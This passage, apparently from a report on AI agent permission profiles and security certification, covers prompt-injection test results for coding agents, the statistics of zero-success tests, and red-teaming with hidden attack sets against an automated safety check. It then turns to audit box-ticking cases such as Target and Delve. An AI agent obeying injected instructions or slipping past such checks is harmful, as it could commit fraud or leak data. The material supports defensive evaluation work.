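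Most tasks in that study rarely reached the limits, while a few accounted for most of the blocked actions. A test using only simple invoices could therefore miss the legitimate work that a profile blocks. The company should also test year-end batches, credit notes and suppliers that really have changed banks.

Using the same tasks under each profile also makes small differences easier to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing results task by task instead of comparing two averages. Some tasks are hard under any profile, and comparing results on the same task removes that source of noise. In one of Miller's examples, this cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third.

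A company can also test for unnecessary permissions. *Aletheia* (2026) removes an agent's permissions one at a time and checks whether the agent still completes the task. The accounts-payable company could use this method to check its decision to deny web access.

### How much a setting adds to each model

The results of testing a profile will apply only to the model tested. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic. The testers tried each of 72 prompt-injection scenarios, which Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times. A successful injection would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

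When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex with full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded. Codex's automatic review reduced that to 5.83%. Against three Claude models with permission checks off, an average of 0.09% succeeded, which would be about two in 2,160 attempts. None succeeded in auto mode. Codex's review prevented far more successful attacks than auto mode did because, without these protections, GPT-5.6 Sol was much more vulnerable than the Claude models.

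Those figures compare two different products, so they can't show how one setting performs with several models. A separate test of browser tasks comes closer because it covers four of Anthropic's models in the same product, with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Anthropic reports the results in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a published account of the model's testing.

| Model, with extended thinking | Attacks that succeeded without safeguards | With auto mode |
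|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

Auto mode reduced the attack success rate by about 31 percentage points for Opus 4.8 but by less than one point for Sonnet 5, so a company can't assume that one model's result applies to another. A vendor could truthfully claim that auto mode stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded on Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, although it prevented about thirty times as many on Mythos 5. Buyers should therefore ask for the success rate without auto mode. A small gain isn't a reason to switch auto mode off, because the company may change models and attackers may find new methods.

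The Trajectory Labs comparison has other limits. Anthropic paid for it and published the results. The attackers developed their attacks against an older Claude model, so stronger attacks may exist for GPT-5.6 Sol or the newer Claude models. Both products used a browser connection built by the testers, which lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

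### What zero successes in 720 attempts proves

Each Claude model in auto mode faced 720 attacks, and none succeeded. This doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The usual upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, it is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications. For 720 independent attempts, the limit is 3/720, or about 0.4%. If the true rate were higher, 720 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

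But the attempts weren't independent, because each scenario appeared ten times. If a model recognises a trick the first time, it will probably recognise it on the next nine attempts. If the repeats added no information, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the limit would be 3/72, or about 4%. Miller describes the usual correction for related cases as a sliding scale between treating repeats as fully independent and treating them as adding nothing. In one set of real results, the correction tripled the standard error.

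The Opus 5 system card reports two tests in which attackers succeeded at almost the same rate but broke very different shares of the scenarios. In one, attackers made 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. All of those successes, about 15, came from a single scenario (7% of the 14). In a similar test of coding tasks, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but the successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios (33%).

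For Trajectory Labs' test, 4% is therefore the safer limit to plan with. Combining the three Claude models doesn't lower it much, since they all faced the same 72 scenarios. The true rate could be far lower than 4%, but the test is too small to show it. To bring the limit below 1%, testers would need about 300 independent scenarios without a successful attack.

The textbook margin of error doesn't work here because it depends on √(s(1 − s)/*n*), where *s* is the observed success rate and *n* is the number of test cases, so it is zero whenever *s* is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

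Repeating each attack is useful because it shows what a persistent attacker can achieve. In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the average success rate across five attacks rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. That average combined attacks that only sent a harmless email with attacks that ran malicious software or stole files, so a company should report each kind of harm separately.

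The rule of three covers only attacks like those in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a system's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on similar questions outside it. A completely new attack may fall outside both. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, August 2026) reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he said worked 80% of the time. For scale, NIST helped analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 models.

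Few companies can run tests of that size, but they can reduce the need for them by relying on firm rules. If the software refuses every payment above €10,000, nobody has to estimate how often the model would resist a request for €50,000. The tester can request payments of €9,999, €10,000 and €10,001, try other ways of making a payment, and confirm that the software handles each correctly. The company can then save its larger tests for harm that no firm rule covers, such as paying an inflated invoice from a genuine supplier.

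### Keeping some attacks back

A developer who knows the test attacks can improve the score by blocking those attacks and little else. Testers therefore keep a second set of attacks hidden and use it only after the developer has made changes.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI safety company tested auto mode's automated check. It placed simulated attacks in records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones with recommendations. After Anthropic changed the check, Apollo Research tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

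According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch about 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 of the other 880. Total misses would fall from 120 to about 78, with the new misses offsetting almost a third of the gain.

Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those rates include attacks Anthropic had already studied, and it doesn't report a separate rate for the hidden set. Still, the improvement on the hidden attacks is good evidence that the changes did more than block known examples. Because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses, the 7% isn't an estimate of failures in ordinary use.

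Apollo Research also points out that the miss rate doesn't count harmless work that gets blocked. A check applied when an agent first writes risky code may block harmless work, but one applied only when the agent runs or publishes the code has fewer chances to stop it. The hidden set should therefore include ordinary tasks as well as attacks, or a developer could improve the miss rate just by blocking more.

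Even a hidden set becomes outdated if the attacks never change. NIST's testers worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against one model using some of the test tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

The accounts-payable company can do something similar on a small scale. One person could write 40 attacks and give the administrator 20 of them to use while adjusting the profile. A colleague would keep the other 20 hidden, along with some ordinary invoices, to test the profile once the administrator had finished. If the administrator then changes the profile because of the results, those 20 attacks are no longer hidden, and the company will need new ones for its next test.

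## How certification turns a profile into box-ticking, and how to detect it

Certification leads to box-ticking when customers reward the certificate but can't see how the agent behaves. A company that loads a stock profile the day before the audit may get the same certificate as one that tests its profile with hidden attacks. Organisation theory explains why this happens, but the evidence on how much harm it does is weaker. Reviewers can often detect box-ticking because a profile in daily use leaves traces such as exceptions, blocked calls and revisions.

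### Why outsiders reward visible signs

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the basic explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal practices because customers, regulators and peers expect them, and that these practices bring approval and resources whether or not they improve the work. If an expected practice would disrupt the work, the organisation can adopt it on paper and carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

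Suppose a large supplier, whose bank details are in the accounts-payable company's ledger, wants to know whether the agent is safe. The supplier can't watch the agent work, so it asks for a certificate. The company could spend €40,000 to tailor and test its profile and have it audited, or €6,000 to load the stock profile and buy a quick audit. If the supplier accepts either certificate, the extra €34,000 makes no difference to its approval. The extra spending might prevent a fraud, but nobody would see that it had, so the manager who saved the money looks better. This can happen without dishonesty, because the manager may sincerely believe that a certified agent is safe.

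A visible sign of security can deter some attackers by itself. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, cite research in which burglars avoided houses with an alarm sticker, and point out that the sticker works whether or not there is an alarm. An agent's certificate is less of a deterrent, because a fraudster who emails fake invoices to a thousand companies will probably never check which are certified.

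### Unused rules and ineffective rules

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two problems that people often call box-ticking: policy–practice decoupling, where an organisation doesn't do what its policy says, and means–ends decoupling, where it follows the policy faithfully but doesn't get the intended result.

If the accounts-payable company passes its audit and then switches off the clerk's approval for payments, that is policy–practice decoupling. It is also symbolic adoption, because the rule still appears in the policy.

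The earlier bank-details fraud is an example of means–ends decoupling. The clerk answered the payment prompt as the policy required, but the company still lost the money.

A test payment would reveal that the prompts were off, but only a simulated fraud would reveal that they were uninformative.

Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to become more common as outside scrutiny grew, because scrutinised organisations carry out more of their policies, including those with no proven benefit. An audit that checks only whether staff follow the procedure could get the prompts switched back on without making them more useful.

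### Security technology and breaches at US hospitals

Angst and colleagues tested whether symbolic adoption makes security technology less effective. Their data cover 3,998 US hospitals in 2005, rising to 5,882 in 2013, or about 80% of the country's hospitals. For each year, they counted how many of up to ten security technologies each hospital had, from firewalls to fingerprint scanners, and noted whether it had a publicly reported data breach. They identified 938 breaches, but they counted a hospital group's breach once for every member hospital, so there were fewer separate incidents.

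No database records whether a hospital adopted its security technology in earnest, so the researchers had to infer it. They used a growth mixture model, which assumes that hospitals belong to two hidden groups and estimates how the risk of a breach changed in each. For a hospital in group *k*, *t* years after 2005,

log(p / (1 − p)) = aₖ + bₖt,

where *p* is the chance of a breach that year, aₖ sets the starting risk and bₖ sets how fast the risk rises or falls. Both can vary with the number of security technologies. The model uses each hospital's breach record to estimate how likely it is to belong to each group.

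The researchers then asked which kinds of hospital tended to be in the group whose risk rose faster. They had used organisation theory to make seven predictions about symbolic adopters, and six held.

| Type of hospital | Why it might adopt symbolically | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a small hospital group | Less scrutiny and fewer resources | As predicted |
| Few beds | Less scrutiny and fewer resources | As predicted |
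| Older | Habits and systems from the age of paper records | As predicted |
| For-profit | Pressure for quick returns | As predicted |
| Faith-based | Other priorities | As predicted, but borderline |
| Slow to adopt new technology | Copies others to gain approval | As predicted |
| Teaching | Other priorities and a culture of openness | The opposite |

Angst and colleagues therefore identified this group as the symbolic adopters and the other as the substantive adopters. The symbolic adopters had the higher predicted risk of a breach from 2006 onwards, and by 2013 the gap was 38 percentage points. The substantive adopters' risk rose between 2005 and 2006, then stayed roughly level. The researchers conclude that the benefits of security technology take at least a year to appear, because staff need time to build it into their work. Even then, the benefit was only that these adopters' risk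 held steady while breaches in general became more common.

The study's main weakness is that nobody observed symbolic adoption. The model sorted hospitals by their breach records, so one group was likely to have a worse record whatever the researchers called it. The characteristics in the table give the label some support, but they could also raise the risk of a breach in other ways, for example because an old hospital may have old computers.

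The symbolic group was also probably small. Only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals (2.1%) had a breach in 2013, so if the predicted gap of 38 points is right, the group included at most about one hospital in twenty. The study is therefore weak evidence of how common box-ticking is.

The published coefficients also imply that by 2013, each additional technology was associated with about 70% higher odds of a breach in the substantive group and about 40% higher odds in the symbolic group, so they don't show that the technology worked better for substantive adopters. The symbolic group's worse record therefore seems to come from a different underlying trend. Angst and colleagues suggest that well-publicised security may attract hackers. A well-equipped hospital may also detect breaches that others miss.

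The evidence for a delay depends partly on 2005, an unusual year because the public list the researchers used had only just begun. They found only nine breaches that year and 202 in 2006. They got similar results without 2005, but excluding it means they can't confirm a rise from 2005 to 2006.

The study suggests that small organisations, which most need a ready-made template, may benefit least from it. A hospital with half as many beds as another had about 40% higher odds of belonging to the symbolic group. Angst and colleagues attribute this to tight resources and less outside scrutiny, which would apply even more to a small firm with no security staff. If they are right, such a firm needs help adapting and checking a profile more than it needs a stricter certificate.

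Overall, the study fits Woods and Seymour's conclusion that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one, but the study can't show how much harm a badly implemented agent profile would do.

### Target's certificate and its breach

The US retailer Target was certified under PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, in September 2013. Two months later, intruders got into its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took the details of about 40 million payment cards. Staff of a US Senate committee concluded in 2014 that Target appeared to have missed several automated warnings from its own security software.

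Target may have been breached so soon after certification because the standard had gaps, because the assessors missed a violation, or because Target let its controls slip after they left. *Compliance Cautions* later found gaps in a newer version of the standard. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) reports that research by Rahaman and colleagues later found an "alarming gap" between the standard as written and as enforced. Target's case shows that a company can own the right tool and get little from it if nobody responds. An accounts department that never reads its agent's log of blocked payments would have the same problem. The case doesn't show that retailers without certificates did any better.

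### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026, anonymous customers accused Delve of faking compliance. Delve, a US start-up that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits, denied it.

*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) describes the experience of one customer who compared their experience with that of other customers. The software allegedly supplied pre-filled forms, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and DeepDelver's company accepted them. Some of the company's own customers never opened the resulting report. Others asked for the results of a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, but the company had never had one and lost several sales.

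The investigation used audit reports that Delve had left publicly accessible. Corporate Compliance Insights reports the allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, but in DeepDelver's analysis, 493 is the number of reports that contain the same sentence about security software on staff devices. Delve replied, according to Inc., that the similarities came from standard industry templates. Such templates could explain why the same sentence appears in so many reports.

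In a SOC 2 report, the company describes its system, while the auditor designs the tests and writes the conclusions. Templates can explain similar descriptions, but identical conclusions are harder to explain because the auditor should reach them separately for each company. In a Type II report, the auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of time. DeepDelver found identical tests and conclusions in all 259 Type II reports in the leak.

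All 259 reports stated that the auditor couldn't test the control on changes in key staff because no significant changes had occurred. Even if only one company in 50 had such a change during its audit period, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about 0.5%. According to DeepDelver, some reports also contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its system.

Delve's chief executive told customers in an email that the claims were false, that their reports remained valid, and that the exposed files were drafts. If they were drafts, auditors might have changed the standard text before signing. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors approved it without really checking it.

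Delve and its backer Y Combinator parted ways in early April, according to press coverage republished by Infinity Compliance. Delve's chief executive apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth and offered customers free repeat audits with a new network of auditors. Delve also said it would stay in business and had found evidence of a breach by someone posing as a customer. In May, Jackson Lewis' *The Delve Scandal* (2026) described the matter as still unfolding and the extent of the alleged practices as unknown.

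Companies that relied on the reports could be held liable if the allegations are true, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out. Buyers of agent profiles should be wary of any vendor that supplies both the settings and ready-written evidence that they work. The vendor can help collect the evidence, but someone else should assess it.

### Accountants on fast audits

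Accountants were already worried about fast, automated audits. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026) describes dozens of software vendors, some of which promise SOC 2 "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Accountants don't use the word "compliance" in these audits, because the auditor gives an opinion on a company's controls. Many vendors refer customers to a network of accounting firms, which may feel pressure to meet the promised deadlines. One experienced auditor said some firms' reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo".

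Those critics compete with the fast auditors for business, and the article mentions the pressure on their fees. Automation is also useful because software can collect evidence directly from a company's systems, which is quicker than asking staff for dozens of screenshots and probably more reliable. It becomes a problem when it replaces the auditor's judgement about what to test.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the rules for SOC 2 audits, has since told the accountants who review other firms' work what to look for. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that one audit file often isn't enough to reveal the problem. If the timetable looks unrealistic or there are other warning signs, the reviewer may compare about five audits led by different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and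 tests suggest the firm didn't adapt its work to each client. The reviewer can then conclude that the audits fell short of professional standards, and the firm may have to change its procedures or pay for outside reviews.

The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. Its proposed new criteria are open for comment until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). In November it proposed changes to how companies describe their systems (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). A more specific description would help a buyer see whether an audit covered the agent, but better criteria won't help if an auditor signs without testing anything.

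### What requirements achieve

Requirements can secure money and attention for work that managers would otherwise postpone. A security manager who wants two hours a week to review agent logs has a stronger case if a contract requires the review. One company in the evaluation of Cyber Essentials said that nobody would have watched its ageing machines without the scheme. But the effect of an audit can fade quickly. Earlier research cited by Stevens and colleagues found that organisations spent a lot of time preparing for an audit, then tended to neglect its findings until the next one approached.

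Many organisations also do more than their standards require. Stevens, who led *Compliance Cautions*, later worked with a new team to survey 40 US security professionals in sectors such as healthcare and finance. Thirty-seven said their organisations had added measures beyond what they believed the rules required, commonly multi-factor authentication and regular reviews of account access. Only ten thought that compliance alone gave an organisation basic security.

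The researchers checked many of the added measures and judged that nearly all went beyond the standards. But they recruited participants partly through personal contacts and asked those people to recommend others, so the sample may favour conscientious organisations. Some added measures also worked badly because nobody managed them well or kept them up to date. The survey shows that certification doesn't have to end an organisation's interest in security, but 37 out of 40 is probably too high for organisations in general.

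Active inspection may help prevent certification from becoming box-ticking. Angst and colleagues cite a study by Levin, who found that US hospitals were more likely to put quality-management programmes into practice when an accreditation body inspected them and enforced its rules. For agent profiles, this suggests that a short certificate that an inspector tests is better than a long one that the company fills in itself.

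### New audits for AI

Buyers will soon see more certificates for agents. In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced one that covers business risk from AI systems and agents, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of its kind (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Before relying on such a certificate, buyers should ask whether the auditor tested the agent by attacking it or only read documents about it.

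Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. The Federal Desktop Core Configuration had a similar problem, because agencies had to submit plans before they had seen the settings. If each company chooses its auditor before anyone has settled what the audit must test, the appointment alone could be enough to satisfy outsiders. The companies could reduce that risk by letting the auditors choose their own tests and publish what they find.

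### Signs that a reviewer can check

Each of the following signs can have an innocent explanation, so a reviewer should treat it as a reason to look further and not as proof of box-ticking.

| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text matches other organisations' reports | Nobody fitted the profile to the job | The companies use the same product for similar work | Whether the tests and results also match |
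| There are no exceptions | Staff get around the rules without recording it | The profile is short and fits a narrow job | The settings in force on several machines |
| The software has blocked nothing | The rules are off, or only record violations | The agent is new, or has few tools | What happens when the agent attempts a forbidden action in a test system |
| Nobody has changed the profile since installation | Nobody has looked at it | Somebody reviewed it and found it still correct | Dated reviews, and any new tools or models since then |
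| The clerk has approved every request | The clerk isn't reading them | Every request was legitimate | Whether the clerk catches a false request in a test |
| The audit took only a few days | The auditor accepted the company's answers | The system is small and software collected the evidence | Which tests the auditor chose and ran |

Identical text in different companies' reports is a stronger sign of box-ticking when it appears in parts that should differ. Two companies can sensibly use the same words for a rule that forbids shell commands, but they are much less likely to have the same risks, sample sizes and test results. A customer that receives several suppliers' reports from one auditor can compare them, much as the AICPA's reviewers do.

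A lack of exceptions is more suspicious in a long profile than in a short one. There were hundreds of Windows settings, and every agency that gave GAO its list had exceptions to them, but a company could easily run ten well-fitted agent settings without any. A long list of exceptions doesn't prove care either, as the Treasury's bare counts showed. The reviewer should pick a few exceptions and ask who approved them and whether they are still necessary.

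A record with no blocked actions is more suspicious the more calls the agent has made. Suppose a working profile blocks one call in a thousand, including harmless mistakes. An agent that has made 200 calls then has an 82% chance of no blocks, so the reviewer can learn almost nothing from an empty record. After 5,000 calls, the chance is about 0.7%. If the agent has any tool that could break a rule, the reviewer should then check whether the rules are in force.

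A profile without revisions may just be new, like many of the agent files in Madatha's study, so the reviewer should compare the date of its last review with the dates of other changes. If the company has replaced the model and connected a new bank since that review, being new no longer explains why the profile hasn't been revised.

A company that knows these signs can fake them, for example by recording a trivial exception every quarter. A conversation about the work is much harder to rehearse. The reviewer can choose a recent blocked call from the log and ask the clerk what the agent was trying to do, what the clerk did next and whether anyone changed the profile afterwards. Somebody who works with the profile should be able to answer in a few minutes, even if the paperwork is untidy.
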